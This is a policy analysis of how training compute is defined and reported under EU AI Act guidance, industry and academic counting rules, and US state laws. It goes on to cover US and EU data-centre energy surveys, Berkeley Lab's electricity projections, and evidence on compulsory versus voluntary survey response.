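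Developers must also count the compute they use to generate synthetic training data, including data they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

The guidelines then list compute that a developer may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access
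- testing the model, including red-teaming
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments in generating data
- training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs help to train the smaller one, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

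Discarded training runs appear on neither list. If a developer abandons a run and learns only that one of its settings was bad, the exclusion for research seems to apply. But if it trains ten complete versions and releases the best, it needed all ten to find that one, just as it needed all 100 samples to find the best ten. Under the Commission's reasoning about synthetic data, every version would then count. A developer could therefore defend either counting discarded runs or excluding them.

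The guidelines also contain a second, narrower definition of training compute for models without systemic risk, which in practice are usually those below 10^25 FLOP. It includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. If such a model has a cumulative total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of it from generating synthetic data, its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model with systemic risk and a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the whole amount counts. A chart of both figures would show a jump at the threshold that comes partly from the change of definition.

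### Permitted methods and the 30% margin

Developers may estimate training compute by any method, including the two standard formulas, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions. All operations count equally regardless of number format, so a developer can't discount 8-bit operations because they are less precise.

The 30% margin makes the threshold less exact. A developer that reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and so has no duty to notify, is still within the margin if the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. For long-run trends, a 30% error equals only about two months of growth in the largest runs. The guidelines' phrase "best judgement" also allows an estimate to miss by more than 30% if the developer honestly believed it was closer.

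One of the Commission's worked examples is probably off by far more. It describes an unnamed language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the 36 trillion given for the next-highest language model in the examples. With 36 trillion tokens, its compute would have been 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and its utilisation about 16%. The hours may include other work, or the real utilisation may have been much lower than 50%. Running both formulas would have exposed the problem, but the guidelines don't require developers to do so.

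### The documentation form

Developers must also keep a record of how they built each model. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, includes a standard form for this record. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has separate columns for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model:

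| Entry | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

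The developer must also describe how it measured or estimated the compute. Neither the public nor companies that build on the model receive the compute figure. The AI Office sees these entries only if it asks for them, and each request must state its legal basis and cover only what the office strictly needs.

The entries for the AI Office are enough to calculate the utilisation that a reported compute figure implies. For example, the form's sample entries of 400,000 days on A100 chips, 200,000 days on H100s and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would together require 86% utilisation. These samples are placeholders for separate boxes and were never meant to describe one model, but an official who received the same numbers in a real filing should question them.

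Checking the reported compute against the model's size is harder, because the form has a field for total parameters but none for active parameters. For Reflection AI's Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, an estimate based on total parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 21. The AI Office might find the active number in the developer's description of the design, or it could ask the developer.

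Energy figures could serve as an independent check on reported compute, but the form lets developers estimate energy from the computing resources they used, or enter "N/A" if their cloud provider has not given them the information.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not, and Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither has committed to using the form. The Act still requires both to document the computing resources used to train their models, though perhaps in a format that is harder to compare.

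### Powers, fines and the first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers have been in force since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it and order a developer to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, whereas the most the US Commerce Department could seek for an unanswered survey was $10,000.

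These fines can also apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, and each request for information must warn the recipient of this, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under the US proposal, a developer that answered incompletely would have had to file again. The European approach gives developers more reason to report accurate figures, though it may also lead their lawyers to prefer answers that are as vague as possible while still complete.

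The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler represents model developers. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the topics. The office has also opened a channel through which whistleblowers could report a model that its developer failed to notify.

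No notification or notified compute figure appears to be public. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission confirms that the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and describes technical discussions with them as its first choice for assessing compliance. These discussions may well improve the figures, because an engineer can explain an odd number before it becomes a legal dispute, but they give outsiders nothing to check. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list would show only which models are in that category. Publishing even just the number of notifications would let outsiders test Epoch's list of models above the threshold.

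Providers have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data, so outsiders can look for missing ones. Within a week of the start of enforcement, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted the available summaries and the models that seemed to lack one. Nobody outside the Commission can make the same count for compute notifications, because they are not published.

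### Two other sets of counting rules

In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI companies, issued guidance on what training compute should include. The guidance, *Measuring Training Compute*, contains several of the rules that the Commission later adopted: every operation counts equally regardless of precision, either standard approach is acceptable, and calculations repeated to save memory do not count.

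The forum explicitly leaves out discarded versions and branches, on the grounds that the final model does not include information from them. It says nothing specific about synthetic data or distillation, but its rule that separately trained models have separate counts would tend to leave out a teacher model. It allows approximations, such as ignoring small parts of the network, that together change the total by less than 5%. This limit is not directly comparable to the Commission's 30%, because it applies to simplifications in the calculation, while the Commission's applies to the whole error, including uncertainty about utilisation.

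The forum describes the hardware approach as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. For EngGPT2's pre-training, this would give nearly five times the true compute. Such an overestimate is not acceptable as a reported figure, but it is acceptable for a first screening, which is one of the uses the forum has in mind, because a model whose estimate is below a threshold even at peak speed must be below it.

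Casper and colleagues argue that the forum's exclusions are loopholes. Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including discarded branches, data curation and the training of teacher models. They regard training several versions and rejecting all but the best as an integral part of making the chosen one.

Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That sum excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the published R1 was itself built on V3's base model, which makes the two projects hard to separate. It still shows that an accurate figure for a final training run can mislead readers about the resources the whole project required.

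Casper and colleagues allow two large exceptions. Developers may leave out compute used to produce open models and data that they obtained from others for free, and compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. They want developers to justify these exemptions in their itemised reports. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, because a developer that buys synthetic data from another company may not know how many operations it took to generate but will know the price.

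If a teacher model's compute counts toward every model distilled from it, a developer that distils one large model into five small ones, including one that runs on a phone, could have all five exceed a threshold intended for the most capable models. An agency that added up the five figures would also count the teacher's compute five times. These are good reasons not to count it. Casper and colleagues' approach suits a regulator that wants to know what went into a product, but a statistical agency would have to remove the overlap before publishing a national total.

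### One model, three totals

The example below applies all three sets of rules to one invented model. The developer trained its own teacher model, generated private synthetic data, abandoned several early runs and released the final model in Europe. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP. I treated the early runs as research under the Commission's rules and counted nothing where the forum gives no specific instruction.

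| Activity | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Post-training for capability | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating synthetic data | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
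| Training the teacher model | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Discarded runs | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **26.3** | **8.0** | **11.0** | **26.0** |

Counting the same work honestly under the three sets of rules gives totals of 8.0 × 10^24, 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest more than three times the smallest. The model is below the European threshold under the forum's rules and above it under the other two.

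The totals could change further depending on how the unclear cases are resolved. The forum's total would match the Commission's if the forum's guidance included synthetic data. The Commission's total would rise to 1.6 × 10^25 if it decided that the discarded runs were more like rejected samples than research.

The developer could also lower the Commission's total to 8.0 × 10^24 without changing the model. If it published the synthetic data, it would no longer have to count the compute used to generate it. The Commission excludes this compute because developers often can't distinguish public synthetic data from other public data, but that reason is weak when the developer generated the data itself. Casper and colleagues suggest closing a similar gap by making developers count resources that they released shortly before starting a project.

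### Definitions and dishonesty

A developer that uses a narrower definition can reduce its total from 2.6 × 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^24 with accurate records and no risk. To get the same reduction by lying, it would have to hide 69% of its compute. If it reported the chip-days accurately and the chips had really achieved 35% utilisation, the false total would imply utilisation of only about 11%, which should prompt questions. It would therefore have to falsify the chip-days too, and perhaps the energy, and risk a fine of 3% of its turnover.

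The invented amounts show only that definitions can have this effect, but real projects suggest that it can be at least as large. The final runs of the Olmo 3 models took about 11% of the project's chip-hours, so counting all the chip-hours would give a total about nine times as large as counting only the final runs. Writer seems to have spent about 80% of its budget on the final run, so the same change would raise its cost figure by only a quarter. Nobody has measured how much developers lie about compute, so the effect of definitions can't be compared directly with the effect of real dishonesty. But a lie as large as the Olmo 3 gap would be very hard to reconcile with the other entries on the form.

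Developers may also have more freedom to choose which compute to count than they did when the EU wrote the Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so most definitions produced similar totals. Developers now rely more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reinforcement learning, and the three sets of rules differ most on these activities.

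The Commission can partly remedy this by placing a model in the higher category for its capabilities, even if its compute is below 10^25. This protects the public if a developer trains a capable model with little compute or counts its compute narrowly. The compute figures will still be comparable only if developers itemise them. An official could use the eight amounts in the example to calculate the total under any of the three sets of rules, but the notification requires only a single figure, so the official would have to rely on the developer's description of its method.

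### California, New York and Illinois

The main state laws on frontier AI use training compute to determine which companies they cover, but their central duties do not include reporting it. California's transparency law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and, for the largest companies, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it does not have to include a compute figure.

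SB 53's threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded runs. If every amount in the example above were ten times larger, the activities that SB 53 names would total 8.0 × 10^25, which is below its threshold, while the Commission's total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The company would make this calculation itself and would not have to tell anyone if it decided it was below the threshold.

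The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A false compute figure in a technical report would not normally break these rules, but it could if, for example, a company had promised to repeat its safety tests whenever training compute quadrupled, then understated the compute and claimed to have kept the promise.

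New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much of California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, the act does not require developers to report compute routinely. But The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large frontier developers. The state would at least learn from a register which companies consider themselves covered.

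Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. How much they reveal about compute will depend on what auditors must test. If auditors test only whether a developer follows its published safety framework, they will need a compute figure only where the framework relies on one.

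## Government surveys of data centres

The first official statistics on AI computing may come from energy agencies rather than AI regulators. Energy agencies have long collected figures from power plants and coal mines, and a data centre is a large electricity customer whatever its computers are doing. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, has tried twice to survey large computing sites. A lawsuit ended the first attempt after a little over five weeks, and the second is still a proposal.

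### The emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners

Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. In early 2024 the EIA had only a rough estimate of how much electricity this used, between 0.6% and 2.3% of the US total (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). The low end is less than Utah's consumption and the high end equals Washington state's.

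The EIA decided to survey the miners. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to question companies normally has to publish its plan, invite comments and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, but there is a faster procedure for emergencies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024), the EIA applied for emergency approval on 24 January 2024 and received it within days. It then sent Form EIA-862 to 82 companies. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the survey, says the EIA requested basic information about the mining sites' locations and energy use. Companies had to send their first answers by 23 February and then report monthly. Those that refused risked civil penalties or criminal prosecution.

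Riot Platforms, a listed mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued on 22 February. They objected to the cost and to handing over confidential information, but mainly to the speed of the process. The EIA had argued that the rising price of Bitcoin would encourage more mining while a cold snap was increasing demand for electricity, and that this could destabilise power markets. The plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first customers to switch off in a cold snap. They could also point out that the Energy Secretary had hinted the previous April that reporting would follow the standard procedure. Members of Congress had been asking for compulsory disclosure since July 2022, which supports the case for a survey. But the EIA could have started the ordinary process then, which makes the emergency harder to justify.

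The next day, a judge temporarily ordered the EIA to stop requiring answers from Riot and the council's members and to seal off the data it already had. Within three days the Office of Management and Budget withdrew its approval. The parties settled on 1 March, and the EIA agreed to destroy every reply it had received and to use the ordinary procedure if it tried again.

The case did not establish that the EIA lacks the power to ask such questions. Federal law lets it demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption", and Riot's lawyer told Rowe that the company would welcome a survey carried out in the usual way. An attorney at the environmental group Earthjustice thought the procedural argument was a distraction from the miners' energy use. That may be a fair guess about motives, but the procedure also affects accuracy, because the comment period lets companies point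 out that a question is ambiguous, or asks for a number they don't keep, before anyone has to answer it.

Michael Gerrard, a professor of energy regulation at Columbia University, made the best case for haste. He argued that if the government was considering controls, it had to act before companies built many more cryptocurrency mines, since the owners would want to keep them running. The same reasoning applies to AI data centres, which companies are building even faster. But the shortcut saved no time and left the EIA with no figures, even from companies that had answered without complaint.

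### The voluntary pilots of 2026

Tristan Abbey, who became the EIA's administrator in September 2025, told Reuters in March 2026 that the agency would build up a "patchwork quilt" of knowledge about data centres before launching a full survey. That month it began three pilot studies, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency had identified 196 companies that operated data centres in those areas, and it asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026).

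The pilots were voluntary because the agency chose to run them under a standing approval for tests of this kind, which does not let it require answers. EIA (2026) described this arrangement in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren and promised a second round in at least three more states, with both rounds finished by 30 September. The agency said the pilots were meant to improve the questionnaire and that the data would "not be official government statistics", although it could use them in research reports.

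That restriction is sensible, because accurate replies about a single site can still produce a poor estimate of the total. Suppose a company has nine old data centres that draw 5 megawatts (MW) each and a new AI campus that draws 200 MW, and it reports on one of the old ones. Scaling up from that site to all ten gives 50 MW, about a fifth of the true 245 MW. The company might have chosen the old site for innocent reasons, perhaps because its records are tidier. To keep the pilots short, the EIA also asked different sets of questions in different places, so for some topics it would not be possible to calculate even an average across the three regions.

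*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticises the pilots for being voluntary and for covering only a fraction of the country's sites. This is a valid objection to using the pilots as statistics but a weaker one to running them, since a pilot can show which questions operators are able to answer. The topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, server metrics and power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A site with a value of 1.3 uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour its computers use. An operator that meters only the site's total supply can report its annual electricity use but would have to guess its power usage effectiveness.

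If 150 of the 196 companies replied, a voluntary survey might be nearly good enough, whereas 30 replies would make a strong case for a mandatory one. The share of companies that left each question blank would show which answers on a future form to distrust. As of the end of November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), a trade-press account of the agency's next step, had found no published results from the pilots.

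### Form EIA-872

On 27 November 2026, the EIA proposed a yearly Data Center Energy Consumption Survey in the Federal Register. The survey form, EIA-872, would go to every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, at a cost of about $1.16 million. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. If the Office of Management and Budget approves the form, the EIA would run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026.

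As Voltgrid News points out, the notice does not specify whether companies would have to answer. They probably would, because Abbey wrote in a letter that the agency planned a mandatory survey under the ordinary procedure, and this notice starts that procedure. The notice also does not list the questions, so commenters cannot yet tell from it whether the survey will keep the server metrics from the pilots.

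A threshold of 1 MW is very low by the standards of frontier AI. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1.26 kW per H100, so a site with roughly 800 of those chips would meet the threshold. A cluster of 40,000 H100s, too small to report under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, would need about 50 MW. The survey would also cover sites that foreign developers rent, because coverage depends on the building's location, not the nationality of the company using the chips.

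Finding all the facilities is harder than setting the threshold. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal, says that a facility can be a whole building, a clearly separate part of one, or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. A bank's computer room inside an office tower could therefore qualify, but a list compiled from property records would miss that sort of site. Missing a few hundred of these would barely change the national electricity total, and would change it less than missing one new campus of several hundred megawatts. New campuses are also the most likely places for frontier training, and the list would need updating far more often than a list of coal mines to include them.

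The workload seems light, at about 8.7 hours a response, compared with about 330 hours a year for each company under the Commerce Department's proposal. Much of what the EIA asks for is on an electricity bill, so 8.7 hours may well be enough for one site. It would not be enough if a company had to cover all its sites in one response, since a company with 40 sites would have about 13 minutes for each.

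The EIA would publish the answers only in aggregate, under the 2018 version of the law that limits such replies to statistical use. This suits operators, whose power contracts are often confidential, but not everyone who asked for the survey. Senator Warren wants to hold data-centre companies accountable for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. National totals can't show whether a particular company has kept its promise, and the agency could not share the individual replies that would show this. Dropping the confidentiality pledge would satisfy the senator but give companies a reason to report whatever figure looked best.

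A bill in Congress would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, and could fine operators whose reports were more than six months late. The bill's 2024 predecessor would have made reporting voluntary. Either version could exist alongside Form EIA-872. A large gap between a company's public report and its confidential answer on the form would be informative, but the rules on statistical use would limit what the EIA could do about it.

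### A second count from the utilities

An advantage of surveying electricity use rather than training compute is that the seller also measures it. Utilities already report their sales to the EIA every year on Form 861, but they group customers into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, so the figures do not separate data centres from shops and offices.

That should change soon. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large energy permitting bill, directs the EIA to revise the form to include computing sites. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reports that the Senate approved the bill in November, that the House passed it by 249 votes to 176 in early December, and that President Trump was expected to sign it.

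With both forms, the EIA could compare the electricity use data centres report with the sales utilities report. The two totals would not match even if every answer were right, because the forms would cover different sites. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes Section 2114 of the bill as covering customers whose main purpose is to house computing equipment, and excluding equipment that supports another business. A bank's computer room could therefore appear on Form EIA-872 but not in the utility's count. A utility might also report many sites below 1 MW that the EIA would never survey directly.

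On-site generation creates a larger gap. Some new data centres have their own gas turbines, and a utility cannot report electricity that it didn't sell. If a campus uses 1 terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year and generates 0.4 TWh of that itself, the utility's figure will understate the campus's consumption by 40%. The EIA asked about on-site generation in its pilots and would need to keep that question for the comparison to be valid.

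A register of large electricity users could help with the list of sites. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to register customers that draw 50 MW or more, apparently as part of the rules for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Comparing that register with the Form EIA-872 filings would easily show which registered sites had not filed. The Commerce Department had no comparable list of training runs, so it could not check for missing reports in this way.

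### Europe's compulsory reports

The European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, half the proposed American threshold, to report every year. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators report figures including their total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, and their water use, and the European Commission publishes aggregates. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

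The member states set the penalties, so an operator may have more reason to report in one country than in another. If two countries have the same number of data centres, the one whose authorities chase late reports will seem to have more in the totals. The total will also rise if reporting improves from one year to the next, even if no new data centres have been built.

A site that trains language models can report the same energy figures as one that streams films, so the scheme's energy data cannot distinguish AI from other uses. An American survey of electricity alone has the same limit.

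### How Berkeley Lab estimates the total

For now, the standard US figures come from a model. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated that US data centres used about 176 TWh in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) puts that at 4.4% of the country's electricity. The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. Use would have to grow about 20% a year from the 2023 estimate to reach that level.

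The model works from the bottom up. It starts with shipments of servers, chips and other equipment, including planned ones, and uses an assumed operating life to work out how many devices are in service. It then multiplies each type by the electricity that one device uses in a year, and adds cooling according to the kind of building and its climate. In outline:

electricity ≈ devices in service × average power per device × hours × overhead

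Suppose a million AI servers each draw 6 kilowatts on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, they would use 52.6 TWh. Multiplying by 1.3 to account for overhead gives an estimate of 68 TWh. If the servers actually average 7.2 kilowatts, the total is 82 TWh, a fifth more than the estimate, even if the shipment records used to count them are perfect.

Smith and colleagues changed the main assumptions one at a time to see how far the 2030 figure would move:

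| Scenario for 2030 | Electricity (TWh) | Change from the main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 649 | |
| Fewer installations of equipment | 578 | −11% |
| More specialised graphics chips | 664 | +2% |
| Shorter working life for AI chips | 590 | −9% |
| AI servers work harder and draw more power when idle | 782 | +20% |
| Low combination | 521 | −20% |
| High combination | 843 | +30% |

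The combined scenarios, which also allow for some further uncertainty, give the published range of 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity. Unlike Epoch AI's 90% intervals, this range has no stated probability of being right.

The result changes most with how hard the AI servers work and how much power they draw when idle. Utilisation is also the weak point in hardware-based estimates of training compute, but there it means the share of a chip's rated operations that it completes. A server can be busy all day, and draw power accordingly, while its chips complete only a fifth of those operations. The number of graphics chips gets far more attention, but it changes the result by only 2% in the case the laboratory tested.

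The previous edition, from 2024, gave a range of 6.7% to 12.0% for 2028. The new range is higher, but it is for 2030, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the laboratory has revised its forecast. Neither forecast has yet been tested against measured consumption.

### What a survey would test

Form EIA-872 could provide a test of Berkeley Lab's model, though not of its main projection. A survey in 2027 would ask about 2026, so it would test the model's estimates for the recent past. That would still be useful, because a projection that starts 20% too low is likely to stay too low. The test would also be more independent than most tests of outside estimates of compute. Berkeley Lab starts from equipment that manufacturers ship, while operators would answer from their meters and bills, so there is no obvious way for an error in one source to affect the other.

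Even a close match could hide errors that cancel out. If the model overestimated the number of servers in service by 25% and underestimated the power used by each one by 20%, its total would be exactly right, but only until the mix of old and new servers changed. To find such errors, the EIA would have to ask about servers as well as electricity, so it matters whether the pilot's server metrics are included in the final form.

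Other estimates can't be used to test Berkeley Lab's in the meantime, because they measure different things. Aldern, in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, describes a Harvard-led study that mapped 403 hyperscale (warehouse-sized) data centres. From the sites' power capacity, the researchers estimated that they use about 82 TWh a year, or 2% of US electricity. This is less than half of Berkeley Lab's total for 2023, but the researchers included only hyperscale sites that they could verify, so the two estimates are compatible, though this doesn't show that either is correct.

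Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, shows how hard these comparisons are. The 142 sites the Harvard-led team found there would account for about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. Dominion bills its customers, so its figure is probably closer to a measurement. But it covers data centres of every size among Dominion's own customers, while the Harvard-led team's figure covers only the largest sites across the whole state. Aldern notes that there is no federal system for checking either figure. A revised Form 861 would at least put every utility's figure on the same basis.

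### From kilowatt-hours to training compute

An accurate national electricity total would still reveal little about any single AI model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 0.31 TWh. A 1% error in a national total of 176 TWh is 1.76 TWh, enough for more than five such runs. A developer could therefore train a frontier model in secret without noticeably changing the total, even if every operator answered honestly. Electricity use at a known site is much more informative and can help an auditor check a developer's reported compute, but the EIA's confidentiality rules would keep that figure from the public.

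Electricity use is also a poor guide to how quickly computing power is growing. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 400 watts and the newer B200 at about 1,000, while peak speed rises from 312 to roughly 2,250 TFLOP/s. At full speed, the newer chip performs nearly three times as many operations per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre replaced its old chips but used the same amount of power, an agency that measured only electricity would see no growth. On a national scale, Berkeley Lab's figures imply that electricity use will grow by 20% a year, whereas the AI computing capacity sold each quarter has lately been doubling every nine months. Part of the difference is that data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

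Low utilisation also makes it harder to estimate compute from electricity use, because chips keep drawing power while they wait for data. Converting electricity into FLOP at the same rate for every stage of EngGPT2's training would give far too high a figure for the later stages, where utilisation was lowest.

The electricity used by a country's data centres and the efficiency of the best chips on sale together give an upper limit on the number of operations those data centres can have performed. Any claim above that limit must be false. The limit is high because it assumes that all the electricity went to the best chips running at full capacity, but it doesn't depend on what developers say about their models. Electricity figures would also help to test Epoch AI's satellite estimates.

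The EIA's survey would come much closer to measuring AI computing if it also asked how many AI chips of each type were installed at each site. The EIA could then publish a national total in H100-equivalents, which outsiders could compare with estimates based on Nvidia's revenue. Operators that own their chips could answer from an inventory, but those that rent out space and power would have to ask their tenants, who may regard the number as secret. Even if building owners answered in full, the survey could count the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent but would not show how those companies use it.

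## Surveys that moved between compulsory and voluntary response

It is still unclear whether data-centre operators will have to answer Form EIA-872. Governments have switched a few other surveys between compulsory and voluntary response while keeping the questions the same, which gives some evidence of how much compulsion matters. None was aimed at AI developers. The largest cases involve households, but the US Census Bureau has also run experiments on manufacturers.

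### American households in 2003

The American Community Survey asks a sample of US households about subjects such as income, schooling and housing, and the law requires them to answer. In 2002 Congress asked what would happen if answering became optional. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) describes how the Census Bureau tested this on the roughly 140,000 addresses it sampled in March and April 2003. The Bureau sent a voluntary version of the mailing to three-quarters of the addresses and a compulsory version to the rest. The usual envelope described a response as "required by law", while a voluntary one described it as "important to your community". Interviewers then telephoned households that had not replied, and visited about a third of those that still had not responded.

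The calls and visits were voluntary for everyone, so only the mail stage had a control group from the same months. For the later stages, the comparison is with spring 2002, when the whole survey was compulsory:

| Measure | Compulsory, 2002 | Voluntary, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by mail | 59.5% | 38.8% |
| Cooperation by telephone | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Cooperation with a visit | 95.6% | 89.0% |
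| Final response rate | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| Share of the original sample interviewed | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Questions completed by those taking part | 94.6% | 94.1% |

Mail cooperation fell by 20.7 points, but 2.2 points of that fall would have happened anyway. Cooperation also fell among households that received the usual compulsory mailing in 2003, to 57.3%. The voluntary mailing accounts for the other 18.5 points.

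The final response rate fell much less than mail cooperation because interviewers who visited in person persuaded many people to respond. But a visit costs about ten times as much as a reply by mail or telephone. The bureau also visits only some of the remaining addresses and weights those it visits to represent the rest, so the response rate could be 93% even though the bureau had interviewed only 60% of its original sample. With fewer interviews, the variance of the estimates would rise by about 23%. Griffin and colleagues calculated that to prevent this, the bureau would have to sample 3.7 million addresses a year instead of 3 million, raising the annual cost from $155 million to $214 million. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives a later estimate of the extra cost, $66.5 million a year as of 2011.

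Spending more could make up for the lost interviews, but it might not correct a bias in who answered. In *Comparison of the 2003 American Community Survey Voluntary versus Mandatory Estimates*, King, Starsinic and Navarro (2012) looked for such a bias by comparing the voluntary households with the compulsory ones from the other ten months of 2003 on more than 400 characteristics. They used the same months of 2002 and 2004 to rule out seasonal differences, which left 112 characteristics on which voluntary response might have changed the result. Some of these are probably flukes, since one comparison in ten would pass their test by chance.

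Even after the standard correction, which reweights respondents to match known population totals, the voluntary survey found fewer people who had moved house in the past year (13.4%, compared with 14.9%) and fewer households with incomes of $200,000 or more (2.1%, compared with 2.4%). The correction removed the difference for only 38 of the 112 characteristics. King and colleagues nevertheless concluded that most analyses would have reached the same conclusions with voluntary data. The richest few per cent of households barely affect most results of a household survey, so this finding would be less reassuring for a survey of an industry in which the largest few companies account for most of the total.

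### Canada's voluntary census form

In 2010 the Canadian government cancelled the compulsory long-form census, and in 2011 it sent out a voluntary National Household Survey instead. The questions were those that would have been on the long form, according to Statistics Canada's *National Household Survey* (2012). The agency had expected a 94% response to a compulsory form and 50% to a voluntary one. It got 68.6%, according to a guide quoted by DIGRS (2014), a librarians' blog. That rate is unweighted, meaning it counts every sampled household equally. Statistics Canada also published rates weighted to allow for its follow-up of a subsample. Ontario's response rate was 67.6% unweighted and 76.3% weighted.

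About 3.1 million households completed the voluntary form, up from about 2.3 million that returned the long form in 2006, because the agency sent it to more households. The sample was therefore large enough for national figures, but the figures for small places were less reliable, and the results were skewed by which households did not respond.

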